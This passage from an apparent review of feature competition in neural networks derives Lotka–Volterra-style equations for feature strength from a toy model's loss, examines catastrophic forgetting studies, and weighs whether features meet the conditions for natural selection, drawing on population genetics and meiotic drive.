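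Pythia's developers shuffled the training text beforehand, so the mix of text stayed about the same throughout training. As the model changed, so did the errors that remained to be reduced.

### When the task changes

Masip and colleagues trace catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills, to two causes. A feature can lose capacity, or it can keep its capacity while later layers no longer read it correctly. Only the second kind of damage is easy to repair, because a new readout can recover the feature.

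They analysed a small model in which a probe, a single direction r, reads an answer from the activations. When the model trains on a new task, each step changes the direction of feature i by an average of

ΔWᵢ = η(βᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼσᵢⱼ) r

Here η is the step size. βᵢ is the average product of feature i's value and the correct answer, which measures how well the feature predicts the answer. γⱼ is how strongly the probe reads feature j, and σᵢⱼ is the average product of the values of features i and j.

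If feature i never occurs in the new task, βᵢ and every σᵢⱼ are zero, so the new loss does not change the feature's direction. The loss also does not maintain the feature, which can still lose capacity in several ways.

The effect is easiest to see if the formula for capacity is rearranged as

C = R²/(R² + S)

where R is the length of the feature's vector and S is the sum of the squared projections of all the other vectors onto its direction. Suppose that an old feature and a new one both have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart. S is then 0.25, and the old feature has a capacity of 0.8. If the new feature grows to length 1.5, S rises to 0.56 and the old feature's capacity falls to 0.64, although its own vector has not moved. If instead weight decay halves the length of the old feature's vector while the new task keeps the new one at length 1, the old feature's capacity falls to 0.5.

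The damage doesn't affect the new loss in either case, because the old feature must be active for the damage to appear, and the new data contain no such inputs. But in the toy networks that rebuild their whole input, the loss still includes false readings of a feature that never occurs. Those networks could lower their loss by shortening that feature's vector, although a more negative bias would remove the false readings just as well.

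Features that occur in the new task but are of no use to it fare worse. For them βᵢ is zero but the σᵢⱼ are not, so each step moves the feature along the probe's direction to reduce the error that the feature helps to cause. Masip and colleagues compared the two situations by training small models on five tasks in a row. The models lost more of their earlier features' capacity when every feature was active in every task but only some mattered than when the tasks used separate features. Adding probes increased the loss of capacity, since it left fewer directions that no probe reads. Adding layers also increased it, and models with several layers forgot somewhat even when the tasks had no features in common.

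The same researchers then studied an image-recognition network as it learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, two at a time. They used crosscoders to follow the five most important features of each task across the five stages of training, and repeated the experiment with four random starts. Accuracy on each task fell as the network learned later ones. The overlap between features, ignoring their lengths, stayed largely stable. The features' lengths mostly fell, except after the second task, which shared features with the first.

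To test whether misreading was to blame, they built new classifiers from the current directions of each task's features. This restored accuracy on the first task but helped only slightly on the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause. All the features they followed stayed active in the later tasks, but those that lost capacity had become less useful for predicting the answer. In the earlier layers, by contrast, features gained capacity as training went on.

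Masip and colleagues call these results preliminary. The network was small, and they had not tested how much the findings depend on the crosscoder, which can extract different features when trained from different random weights. In a variant where the network had to choose among the classes from all the tasks, the features overlapped more.

### Weak features under heavy overlap

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, built their data from known features, so they did not have to extract any. A fixed random network turned each combination of the 50 features into a signal of 2,000 numbers, and a second fixed rule assigned the signal to one of 25 classes. The trainable network had to classify the signals through a layer of only nine dimensions, or five in another version. Each task used its own set of features. To measure a feature, they fed in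 the signal for that feature alone and recorded the activations.

They then fitted a differential equation for how fast a feature's length changes, given its length R, the overlap S and the time since the network first encountered it. Features with small R and large S, which have the least capacity by the formula above, shrank fastest. Long vectors resisted shrinking even under heavy overlap. Features also became more stable with time since the network first encountered them. Overlap generally grew as tasks accumulated, though it dipped briefly at the start of each new one. Sparser features overlapped more, but they also tended to have longer vectors, so more superposition did not always mean more forgetting.

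The equation is less reliable than these patterns. Wasilewski and colleagues allowed terms up to the tenth power, and the terms the fit selected varied from run to run, although the signs of the main effects were stable. They also tracked vector lengths rather than how accurately the network classified old examples, and gave every feature the same sparsity.

Their network also trained with a replay buffer, a small store of examples from earlier tasks mixed into the new data. The loss therefore still included some errors on the old features, unlike in the model that Masip and colleagues analysed. Replay effectively makes the old features rare, so they have less weight in the loss than common features, as rare features do in the toy models. Without replay, the old features have no weight, because capacity is allocated according to the loss on the current data.

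## Does it resemble competition between species?

Ding and colleagues called their frequencies "species" and fitted equations to the training curves. A more direct test is to derive from a network's loss how each feature's strength changes under gradient flow, then compare the result with the equations ecologists use for competing species. For the linear version of the toy network, the two sets of equations have the same form.

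### How ecologists model competition

The standard model is the Lotka–Volterra competition equations. For two species with population densities N₁ and N₂, each measured in units of the density at which that species would settle on its own, they are

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − N₂ − α₂₁N₁)

Each r is the growth rate of a small population without competitors. N₁ multiplies the bracket because a population twice as large has twice as many offspring. Inside the bracket, crowding by either species slows growth. The competition coefficient α₁₂ compares the two effects. If it is 0.5, a unit of species 2 slows species 1 half as much as a unit of species 1 does. *Modeling species co‐occurrence effects to inform invasive barred owl management* applies equations of this kind to barred owls and northern spotted owls, with coefficients that combine the effects of shared resource use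 and direct harm.

Suppose species 2 has settled at a density of 1 and a few members of species 1 arrive. The bracket for species 1 is then 1 − α₁₂, so the newcomers multiply if α₁₂ is below 1 and die out if it is above 1. *Synthetic Ecosystems* lists the three possible outcomes. If both coefficients are below 1, each species can invade the other and they coexist. If only α₁₂ is below 1, species 1 drives species 2 to extinction, and if only α₂₁ is below 1, species 2 drives species 1 to extinction. If both are above 1, the initial densities determine which species wins.

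Extinction by a competitor is called competitive exclusion. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Hardin (1960) stated the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He illustrated it with an imaginary bank that pays one depositor 2 per cent compound interest and another 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half of each depositor's savings. The second depositor eventually has practically all the money. If they start with equal savings, the second has a thousand times as much as the first after about 70,000 interest payments.

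*Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems*, a review, credits MacArthur and Levins with extending the competitive exclusion principle to several resources. Hening and Nguyen (2018) give a precise version in *The competitive exclusion principle in stochastic environments*. If species affect each other only through resources they can use up, and each species' growth rate is a linear function of those resources, at least one species dies out whenever there are more species than resources.

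The proof is easiest to follow with two species and one resource, R. Their growth rates per individual are b₁R − d₁ and b₂R − d₂, where the b's measure how well each species uses the resource and the d's are death rates. Multiplying the first rate by b₂ and the second by b₁, then subtracting, cancels R and leaves the constant b₁d₂ − b₂d₁. So b₂ ln N₁ − b₁ ln N₂ changes at that constant rate. Neither population can grow without limit, so one must shrink towards zero unless the species are exactly tied and the constant is zero. With more species than resources, some combination of growth rates always cancels every resource in this way.

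### Deriving the same equations from a loss

Without biases, and with independent feature values that have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the loss of the linear toy network of Elhage and colleagues is the sum of feature benefit and interference given earlier:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − nᵢ)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Each overlap appears in the loss twice, once as an error on feature i and once as an error on feature j. Gradient flow changes the arrow of feature i at the rate

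dWᵢ/dt = 4Iᵢ(1 − nᵢ)Wᵢ − 2 Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Iᵢ + Iⱼ)(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)Wⱼ

The first term lengthens the arrow until its strength is 1. The second reduces the arrow's overlaps with the others by shortening it, turning it, or both.

Strength is the dot product of the arrow with itself, so it changes at twice the rate Wᵢ · dWᵢ/dt. The squared dot product of two arrows equals nᵢnⱼcos²θᵢⱼ, where θᵢⱼ is the angle between them. Substituting gives

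dnᵢ/dt = 8Iᵢnᵢ(1 − nᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ αᵢⱼnⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ + Iⱼ)cos²θᵢⱼ / (2Iᵢ)

These are Lotka–Volterra equations with strength in place of population density and a growth rate of 8Iᵢ. The coefficient contains Iⱼ because the loss also includes the harm feature i does to feature j. Perpendicular features have a coefficient of 0 and do not compete. Two equally important features on the same line have a coefficient of 1, which makes them complete competitors in Hardin's sense.

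The angle between two features affects how strongly they compete, as diet does for species. *Theoretical ecology without species* (2015) describes a model by MacArthur in which two types of organism compete more strongly the more their resource preferences overlap, as measured by a dot product. In the network, the dot product is squared, so features pointing in opposite directions compete as strongly as features pointing the same way.

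*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives similar equations for a different kind of network. The training equation for that network has no general solution, but if the matrices that represent the data all share the same perpendicular axes, gradient flow reduces to generalized Lotka–Volterra equations with one "species" per axis. Two axes can then compete or cooperate, whereas the coefficients in the linear toy network are never negative. The result requires the data to fix the axes in advance, and a feature in the toy network has no such fixed axis unless the layer has only one dimension.

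### Two features in one dimension

In one dimension cos²θ is always 1. If feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance 0.5, then α₁₂ = 1.5/2 = 0.75 and α₂₁ = 1.5/1 = 1.5, so

dn₁/dt = 8n₁(1 − n₁ − 0.75n₂)

dn₂/dt = 4n₂(1 − n₂ − 1.5n₁)

Feature 1 can invade when feature 2 is at full strength, because 0.75 is below 1, but feature 2 cannot invade in the reverse case, because 1.5 is above 1. Feature 1 therefore excludes feature 2, which matches the best linear solution, where the less important feature is not represented.

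The table follows the contest over training time when feature 2 starts with nine times the strength of feature 1.

| Time | Strength of feature 1 | Strength of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Feature 2 grows at first because there is still spare capacity. It peaks at about 0.39, near when feature 1 catches up, and then declines. The total strength rises towards 1 without passing it.

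Subtracting one growth rate from the other shows how much the head start matters. The logarithm of n₁/n₂ rises at the rate

4(I₁ − I₂)(2 − n₁ − n₂)

The total strength stays below 2, so this rate is positive whenever feature 1 is more important. A head start can delay the result but not change it, unlike in the networks that learned S₄. A pair of features in this linear model never has the ecological outcome in which either competitor can win, because the coefficient of the more important feature is at most 1.

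If the two features are equally important, both coefficients are 1 and the ratio of their strengths never changes. For example, strengths that start at 0.01 and 0.09 end at 0.1 and 0.9.

Hardin argued that ecologists can ignore such ties because no two species multiply at exactly the same rate. In a toy network, researchers can create exact ties by giving features the same importance. The closest case to a tie in Hardin's article is a series of experiments by Thomas Park, who kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, but the winner varied even when Park tried to hold the conditions constant.

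Hardin also admitted that observation alone cannot refute the principle. If two similar species continue to coexist, an ecologist can conclude that they must differ in some way nobody has noticed. A toy network avoids this problem because the importances and angles are known, so one can calculate the coefficients before the competition ends.

### Similar equations, different causes

A population grows in proportion to its size because individuals reproduce. A feature in the toy network also grows in proportion to its strength, but the reason is that the network uses the same arrow to write the feature into the activations and to read it back. When the arrow is short, a small change to it has little effect on the output, so the gradient is small.

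With separate weights for writing and reading, a feature can grow from zero strength. Suppose a feature's value x becomes abx, where a is the writing weight and b the reading weight, and the loss is (1 − ab)². Gradient flow changes a at the rate 2b(1 − ab), so if a is 0 and b is 0.5, a starts to grow at a rate of 1. If both weights start small, growth is still roughly exponential at first, as in a population.

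Self-limitation also has a different cause. Members of a species usually limit each other's growth by using up something they all need. A feature stops growing at a strength of 1 because the network's output then matches the feature's value, and a longer vector would make the output too large. This happens even if the feature is alone in a layer of a thousand dimensions.

Weight decay acts like a death rate. If it shrinks every arrow at a rate λ, it adds −2λnᵢ to the equation, and a feature without competitors survives only if its importance exceeds λ/4. With λ = 1, a feature of importance 1 settles at a strength of 0.75, and a feature of importance 0.2 shrinks to zero.

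### Taking turns

Ecologists have long known of communities that seem to have more species than their resources should allow. The standard example is the paradox of the plankton, in which many species of phytoplankton coexist while competing for a few resources. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, showed that any number of species can live on a single resource if each has its own growing season.

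In their model, a species grows only during its season and dies back quickly afterwards. When the next species' season begins, the others are using little of the resource, so even a very rare species can increase. As long as every species grows on average when it is rare, none dies out.

Sparse features share a dimension in a similar way, with inputs corresponding to seasons. Two features that point in opposite directions along a dimension can share it well if they are rarely active on the same input. A species' population shrinks between seasons, but a feature that is absent from an input keeps its arrow at full length, and only its activation falls to zero. Population density therefore corresponds to activation when features take turns, rather than to strength, as it did for exclusion.

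Sharing by turns also needs a ReLU, which the network that gave the Lotka–Volterra equations does not have, and a ReLU changes the equations.

How much the equations change depends on how often features are active together. In a ReLU network without biases, if features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one, negative interference does not increase the loss. Repeating the derivation then gives the same equations with all rates reduced by the same factor, except that αᵢⱼ becomes 0 whenever the two features' arrows are more than 90 degrees apart.

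In the one-dimensional example, the outcome now depends on the random starting weights. If the features of importance 1 and 0.5 start on the same side of zero, the coefficients are still 0.75 and 1.5, and feature 2 fades. If they start on opposite sides, both coefficients are 0 and both features grow to full strength. Under gradient flow, an arrow's length cannot pass through zero, so feature 2 cannot change sides. Actual training takes finite steps on random samples of data, which can move a very short arrow across zero.

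When both members of an opposed pair are active, ReLU may cut off the reading of whichever feature has the smaller signal. The average error then does not depend on the features' strengths in the simple way that Lotka–Volterra equations require. Biases complicate the relationship further.

Some ecological models also allow far more species than resources. *Biodiversity is enhanced by sequential resource utilization and environmental fluctuations* reports simulations with a fluctuating supply of resources, in which an average of 28.2 species survived on seven resources. The number of surviving species grew slightly faster than the square of the number of resources, so doubling the resources would more than quadruple the number of species. Under the simple formula of Guo and colleagues, doubling the dimensions of a layer below the critical width only doubles the number of features it represents.

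Armstrong and McGehee also found that species can generate their own fluctuations, without seasons. Three species on three resources rise and fall in an endless cycle, and any number of other species can live on a fourth resource by growing at different points in that cycle. This requires growth rates that are not linear functions of the resources, which is more realistic than linear growth because every species has a maximum growth rate. They concluded that the exclusion principle applies only to species coexisting at fixed densities. Features under gradient flow cannot coexist through cycles of this kind, because the loss falls whenever the weights change, so the network never returns to an earlier state.

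### Features change direction during the contest

In a layer with several dimensions, the arrows turn as they grow, which changes their competition coefficients. For example, three features in a plane might have importances of 1, 1 and 0.9 and start 120 degrees apart. If the angles stayed fixed, the equations would have a stable solution with all three present, at strengths of about 0.68, 0.68 and 0.64.

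In the actual linear network, the two more important features turn until they are perpendicular. The third feature's vector then overlaps equally with both. Its two coefficients add up to 1.06, so it shrinks to zero. The fixed-angle solution has a loss of 0.97, and dropping the third feature reduces the loss to 0.90.

This also affects the rule that the number of resources limits the number of survivors. According to *Stochastic competitive exclusion leads to a cascade of species extinctions* (2016), the limit in the ecological equations is the rank of the interaction matrix, which is the number of independent rows in the table of coefficients. For equally important features at fixed angles in m dimensions, the rank can be as large as m(m + 1)/2, which is 3 in a plane and 20,100 in a layer of width 200. Fixed angles would therefore allow many more features than dimensions, even without ReLU.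 When features differ in importance, the linear network keeps only m of them because the arrows are free to turn.

A change of direction can even reverse a feature's decline. Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, have importances of 1 and 0.5 and are at full strength. A third feature, with importance 0.8, starts with a strength of 0.01, 99 per cent of it along A. Its coefficient with A is 1.11, so it starts to shrink.

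If that coefficient stayed the same, the third feature would disappear. But the part of its strength along A shrinks at a rate of 0.8, while the part along B grows at a rate of 1.2, because the third feature is more important than B. Its total strength falls to about 0.003 at time 2, then recovers to 0.01 by about time 3.8 and 0.04 by time 5. It eventually replaces B, although the features' strengths alone would have suggested early on that it would lose.

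Species can also become less similar. When two species compete for the same food, natural selection can favour individuals that eat something else, a process ecologists call character displacement. This usually takes many generations, so an ecologist can often treat the competition coefficients as fixed while populations grow and shrink. In the toy network, by contrast, each gradient step changes the length and direction of a feature's arrow together.

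*Neural Succession* (2026), a study of networks that learn a series of tasks, tested whether fixed coefficients work in practice. It calculated competition coefficients from the network's Jacobian, which measures how strongly its outputs respond to small changes, and used them in Lotka–Volterra equations to predict parts of the training run not used for fitting. The equations failed to beat simple baselines, such as assuming a constant rate of change or shuffling the coefficients, in all 60 cases. The median R² was −29.2, so the squared errors were about 30 times as large as those from always guessing the average.

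The equations also failed the test when they were fitted only within short windows, where the coefficients might have been stable, so drift in the coefficients is probably not the only problem. The study looked for limiting resources inside the network and could identify them in only 1.9 per cent of cases. It set the pass marks for its tests in advance. The networks were forgetting a good deal, so the tests did not fail for lack of anything to predict. A coarser measure, calculated for each transition between tasks, did rank the transitions by how much the network forgot. The study therefore applies its ecological account to transitions and not to single features.

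### Nothing is born and nothing dies

A feature's strength differs from a population's size because it is the length of a single vector, not a count of separate individuals. Doubling that length does not create a second copy of the feature that could change independently. A species with no individuals left is extinct unless others arrive from elsewhere, but a vector has no minimum length below which the feature is gone.

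A feature can therefore recover from a strength so low that it would mean extinction for most species. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, training revived frequencies that had started with a signal of only one millionth. In the linear toy network, only an arrow of exactly zero length cannot recover, and random starting weights almost never produce one.

### Ecosystems that resemble learning networks

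Power, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *What can ecosystems learn?*, made the comparison in the other direction. They compared a species to a neuron, its density to the neuron's activity, and the competition coefficient between two species to the weight of the connection between two neurons. Their main result is that natural selection changes the coefficient at a rate proportional to the product of the two species' densities. This is because an individual benefits from a mutation that reduces the harm its species suffers from a competitor. Such mutations arise more often when the individual's own species is common, and they help more when the competitor is common.

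Hebb's rule, a simple model of learning in the brain, has the same form. It strengthens the connection between two neurons in proportion to the product of their activities. Power and colleagues simulated 400 competing species in an environment that alternated between two states, each favouring a different set of species. They let the densities settle before each small change in the competition coefficients, and assumed that a species could compete less with some species only by competing more with others. The evolved community had two stable states, which matched the two past environments. It returned to one of them from any starting densities, and could recover a full state from a few of its species, much as some neural networks recall a whole pattern from a fragment.

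The resemblance does not make features like species, because nothing in the comparison corresponds to features. Hebb's rule also needs no error signal. Power and colleagues assumed that selection acts only on individuals, so the community's overall performance does not guide the changes. In the toy networks, however, every change in a feature's strength or direction follows the gradient of a loss that covers all the features.

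## Do features have a fitness of their own, as genes do?

Under gradient flow, features can follow the same equations as competing species, but the comparison with genes also requires something in training that corresponds to leaving copies. Biologists and philosophers have listed the conditions a population must meet for natural selection to act on it. None of these conditions requires DNA or even living things, so we can check whether a network's features meet them.

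### What natural selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents that leave more descendants tend to have offspring that do so too. Anything that meets these conditions can evolve by natural selection, whatever the mechanism of inheritance.

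Even single molecules can meet the conditions. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues put an RNA molecule into a solution with a copying enzyme and raw materials. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which multiplied faster than the original. When a chemical slowed copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. At those rates, the mutant's ratio to the original grows about 40,000-fold in an hour. But Lewontin rules out natural selection among the first complex molecules on Earth, because none yet served as a template for another.

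Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that a trait must be heritable to evolve by natural selection, but fitness need not be. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to fitness from then on.

A trait can also be heritable and linked to having more offspring without the population changing. Godfrey-Smith gives an example with three short and three tall individuals. One tall individual has seven offspring, four tall and three short, and each of the others has one offspring of its own height. Tall individuals have more offspring on average, and their offspring are taller on average, but half of the next generation is tall, as before. The philosopher Samir Okasha would solve this by requiring that an individual's fitness be correlated with the average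 character of its offspring. Godfrey-Smith objects that this could hold even when all the parents are the same height, if those with the most offspring happened to have tall ones, and selection would then have no differences in height to act on. Godfrey-Smith summarizes natural selection as change due to variation that is inherited and causes different rates of reproduction.

Either account requires knowing which individuals are the offspring of which. Godfrey-Smith (2009) says in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that all talk of heritability and fitness requires this.

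Random variation is not one of the listed conditions. Godfrey-Smith accepts that Darwinian evolution can occur when variation is biased towards improvement, although selection may then explain less of the result. So the fact that gradient descent changes weights in a helpful direction does not by itself rule it out as a form of natural selection.

### How alleles compete

Each chromosome has room for one allele at a given place, or locus. If there are two alleles and one makes up a share q of all the copies in the population, the other makes up 1 − q. In the next generation, the share of the first allele is

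q′ = q × w / w̄

where w is the allele's fitness, the average number of copies that each of its copies leaves, and w̄ is the average over all copies of both alleles. The shares always add up to 1, much as the capacities in a fully used layer add up to its width.

The two totals are fixed for different reasons. Lewontin notes that natural selection does not require a scarce resource, since it occurs even when two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use. Suppose the strains start in equal numbers, and one doubles every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After an hour, the first has grown eightfold and the second fourfold, so the second strain's share has fallen from a half to a third although nothing has harmed it. By contrast, when a feature in a full layer loses capacity, interference makes up more of its raw reading. Some biologists and philosophers give competition a larger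 role in natural selection. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) argues that reproductive competition is a core attribute of the populations that can undergo natural selection in its full form.

Most animals carry two alleles at each locus and pass on one to each offspring. *Selfing Promotes Spread and Introgression of Segregation Distorters in Hermaphroditic Plants* states Mendel's law of segregation, under which each allele has an equal chance of being passed on. Neither allele can then gain an advantage over the other within the same body, so an allele spreads only if the organisms that carry it leave more offspring than average.

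An allele's fitness therefore also depends on its partners. Suppose that organisms with no copies of allele A have a fitness of 0.9, those with one copy 1, and those with two copies 0.8. When A is rare, nearly every copy is paired with the other allele and has a fitness of about 1, so A spreads. As A becomes more common, more of its copies are paired with each other and its fitness falls. When A's share reaches one third, both alleles have a fitness of 0.93, so their shares stop changing.

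That share also gives the highest average fitness the population can have. In general, if mating is random and each type of organism has a constant fitness, an allele's share changes in one generation by

Δq = q(1 − q)/(2w̄) × dw̄/dq

The last factor is the rate at which the population's average fitness rises as the allele becomes more common. So an allele spreads only while its spread raises average fitness, much as a feature under gradient flow grows stronger only while its growth lowers the loss.

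Nearly every gene has a fitness of its own, even though its success depends on the whole organism. An allele under fair segregation has many copies, in many bodies and alongside different other genes, and its fitness is the average success of those copies in leaving further copies. So the fact that a feature's growth depends on the performance of the whole network does not by itself show that the feature has no fitness of its own.

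### When inheritance is unfair

Some alleles reach more than half of their carrier's offspring, an effect called meiotic drive after meiosis, the cell division that makes sperm and eggs. One example is the mouse t haplotype, a block of linked genes that makes up about a third of a chromosome. In *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013) mated males that had one copy with females that had none, and 89.7 per cent of 175 offspring inherited it. When the mother was the carrier, 51.8 per cent of 203 offspring did, which is consistent with an even chance of inheriting it. Embryos that inherit two copies die, and litters from two carriers were about 40 per cent smaller.

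*Bypassing Mendel's First Law*, a review of such cases in mammals, reports that the haplotype's poison leaves rival sperm moving vigorously but making no progress, and that the t haplotype can be passed to up to 99 per cent of the offspring.

Suppose, as a simple model, that the t haplotype reaches 90 per cent of a male carrier's offspring and half of a female carrier's, that two copies are always lethal, and that one copy does no harm. While the haplotype is rare, the proportion of mice that carry it grows by 40 per cent per generation. The proportion settles at two thirds of adults, and from then on a fifth of all embryos die. Under fair segregation, a lethal allele like this would slowly disappear. Lindholm and colleagues followed a free-living population in a barn, where four of the 12 founders were carriers in 2002. In 2005, carriers made up an average of 65 per cent of males at mating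 time. This is close to the model's two thirds, although in such a small population the match could be partly luck.

Other genes in the same body benefit from stopping a driver. *Segregation Distorter*, a set of linked genes in fruit flies, kills sperm that carry a particular target sequence. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, found that without suppressors, males passed it to all of their offspring instead of half. More than half of the 90 strains they tested had suppressor genes elsewhere in the genome, and males with one strong suppressor had about twice as many offspring as males without it (225 against 104). Despite its transmission advantage, *Segregation Distorter* occurs at frequencies below 10 per cent in natural populations.

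Both the driver and the ordinary allele have a fitness. Drive makes the allele's fitness easier to tell apart from the organism's, because it raises the allele's fitness while lowering the organism's.

### Features against the conditions

Features easily meet the condition of variation. They differ in importance, frequency, strength and direction, and even otherwise identical features start training with different random vectors. Some also do better than others, often because of their own properties. For example, a more important feature can exclude a less important one.

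It is hard to assign features a fitness like that of genes because a feature's vector can grow but never becomes two. Treating each training step as a generation, with the updated vector as the offspring of the old one, doesn't solve this. Every feature would leave exactly one offspring per step, whether it grew or shrank, and selection requires differences in reproduction.

Features do not reproduce, so they have no inheritance either. A feature's vector closely resembles the vector from the previous training step, but only because the same feature has persisted, as a stone does from one day to the next. Godfrey-Smith's test of inheritance is whether offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population, so it needs at least two generations of separate individuals.

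The closest thing to a population of copies is in the modular-addition networks of He, Wang and colleagues, where each neuron ends up responding to a single frequency. The number of neurons that respond to a given frequency rises during training, but this isn't reproduction, because no neuron acquires its frequency from another.

Copying does take place when developers train many networks, delete the worst and continue from duplicates of the best. Some networks then leave more offspring than others. This is artificial selection, which meets Godfrey-Smith's conditions as well as natural selection does. But all of a network's features are copied together, including useless ones, and Godfrey-Smith does not count a trait as selected if it spreads only because it accompanies a useful one. In sexual species, recombination gradually separates the two traits, so the useless one loses its advantage.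 Nothing in this procedure separates features in the same way.

### Does growth in strength count as success?

A defender of the genetic reading could drop the requirement for copies and measure a feature's success by its strength. The feature's fitness over a training step would be its new strength divided by its old one. Suppose a step changes two features' strengths from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.6. Their fitnesses are 1.5 and 1, and the average, weighted by old strength, is 1.125. The first feature began with ¼ of the total strength, and the equation for alleles gives its new share as ¼ × 1.5/1.125 = ⅓, which matches the actual share of 0.3/0.9.

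The equation is always correct because it is arithmetic, and it also holds for the balances of two savings accounts or the heights of two children. For it to describe natural selection, something more must be true of alleles, and Lewontin's treatment of the body's own cells suggests that they must reproduce. Lewontin counts wound healing and cancer as selection among cells because some types of cell divide faster than others. A branch that thickens faster than its neighbour also grows at the neighbour's expense, but it does so without reproducing.

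Copying matters because each copy can change independently. Suppose a gene has one useful mutation and would benefit from a second, which arises in one of every 10,000 copies per generation. If only one copy has the first mutation, the second will take about 10,000 generations to appear beside it. If 1,000 copies have the first, it will take about ten generations. In this way, selection can build an eye or a brain out of many small improvements.

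Gradient descent doesn't need to make many copies of an improvement before building on it, because each step starts from the result of the last. So complex features in a trained network are not evidence that features reproduce. Strength can still be a useful measure of a feature's success, but treating it as fitness doesn't make biologists' findings about genes apply to features.

### Selection by survival alone

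Some philosophers argue that selection does not need reproduction. Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, uses an example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. Granite contains grains of quartz and feldspar. As it weathers, the feldspar turns to clay and the quartz survives, so the grains on a beach are on average more resistant than those in the rock. Quartz grains leave no offspring, but they make up a larger share of the grains because they resist weathering.

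Bourrat simulated a population of this kind with 5,000 members. Each had a fixed chance of surviving each round, drawn at random between 0 and 0.99. After ten rounds, about 410 should remain, and the population's average chance of survival should have risen from 0.50 to 0.91. Eventually all the members disappear.

The Darwinian account that fits features best is the one that defines fitness as the chance of persisting, which for a feature means lasting until the end of training. In the modular-addition experiments of Ding and colleagues, weight decay shrank all the frequencies, and only the few that the loss sustained remained at the end.

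The comparison with quartz grains is still approximate. A frequency fades partly because others have already removed the error that it could have reduced, while a quartz grain's survival does not depend on the other grains. Training also sometimes revived frequencies that had almost vanished, but a grain that has turned to clay does not come back. Survival can explain only the features that exist at the start, and many of the features that Ge and colleagues followed in language models formed during training.

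Bourrat reports two objections to counting survival alone as natural selection. Godfrey-Smith finds the extension artificial. Okasha calls it weak selection and considers it uninteresting because it cannot produce adaptations. Bourrat replies that complex adaptations are possible in principle without reproduction but extremely unlikely, since a series of lucky mutations would have to occur in the same individual. In Bourrat's simulations, reproduction and heredity could evolve in a population that at first did not reproduce, once mutation gave some members the ability to produce others.

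As Bourrat says, the name for this process is largely a matter of words, but the choice affects what one should expect from a network. Survival alone can preserve a useless feature if nothing removes it, such as a feature that no longer occurs in the data, in a network trained without weight decay. But survival alone cannot make such a feature spread at the expense of useful ones, the way the t haplotype spreads.

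### Do Darwinian accounts apply to circuits?

*Fruit of Preterition*, a 2026 essay, presents a theory called coalitional Darwinism that its author wants "to apply to circuits in Claude". Claude is a language model made by Anthropic, and a circuit is a group of connected parts that together perform some job. The theory begins with replicators, things that get copied, such as genes. Cooperating replicators can form a larger unit if they keep out cheats from elsewhere, police cheats that arise inside, and suppress competition among themselves. Selection then acts on the unit as a whole, and its members become something like its genome.

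Selection never makes the members perfectly cooperative, because chance hides small differences in fitness. In a population of size N, selection cannot reliably act on a difference smaller than about 1/N. Members usually outnumber the units they form, so selection among members can be sensitive to gains whose cost selection among units misses. If a member gains s and costs its unit r × s, the essay gives the range in which cheating can persist as

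1/N(members) ≤ s ≤ 1/(r × N(units))

With a million members, a thousand units and r = 1, cheats can persist if their gain is between one part in a million and one part in a thousand. The author suggests that competing circuits in a language model might produce an equivalent of policing, such as circuits that detect anomalies.

If training produces a single network with one copy of each circuit, it is unclear what either N should be. The part of the theory about noise might carry over. Gradient descent estimates the gradient from a sample of training examples, and smaller samples give noisier estimates, so sample size might stand in for population size. The essay also notes that most small changes have almost no effect on performance, both in evolution and in neural network training. The part about cheating depends on members that reproduce faster than their rivals, which a larger sample of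 text does not provide. The author calls the biology "an elaborate metaphor for neural networks" and leaves the mathematics for networks to later posts. The author also admits that persistent lineages would be difficult to identify among the chemical pathways in cells, one of the essay's own biological examples.

Sceptics deny that gradient descent selects among candidates. Natural selection begins with a varied population, removes some members and lets the rest multiply. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights and never accepts or rejects candidates.

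One reply is that gradient descent selects among all the small steps it could take from its current position. But the steps it doesn't take never exist, so they cannot die out or leave fewer descendants. Gradient descent selects a step only in the sense that a driver selects a route. Another reply is that the random starting weights contain a pool of partial circuits, and training strengthens some and lets others fade. This describes the early competition between frequencies in modular addition fairly well, but it is selection by survival, and it leaves out the features that training builds later.

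The sceptics are right that gradient descent involves no reproduction, so evolutionary results that depend on some copies outnumbering others don't apply to a single network. Comparisons with evolution can still be useful, because some results in evolutionary theory depend instead on noise, on small steps or on many changes having little effect, and these could hold for networks too.

### What a feature like a driving gene would have to do

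The t haplotype spreads by harming rival sperm, and the population is worse off as a result. A comparable feature would have to cause updates that strengthened it but left the total loss higher than it would otherwise have been. Noisy gradients and overlarge steps sometimes increase the loss and lengthen a feature's vector, but only by chance, much as allele frequencies change at random in genetic drift.

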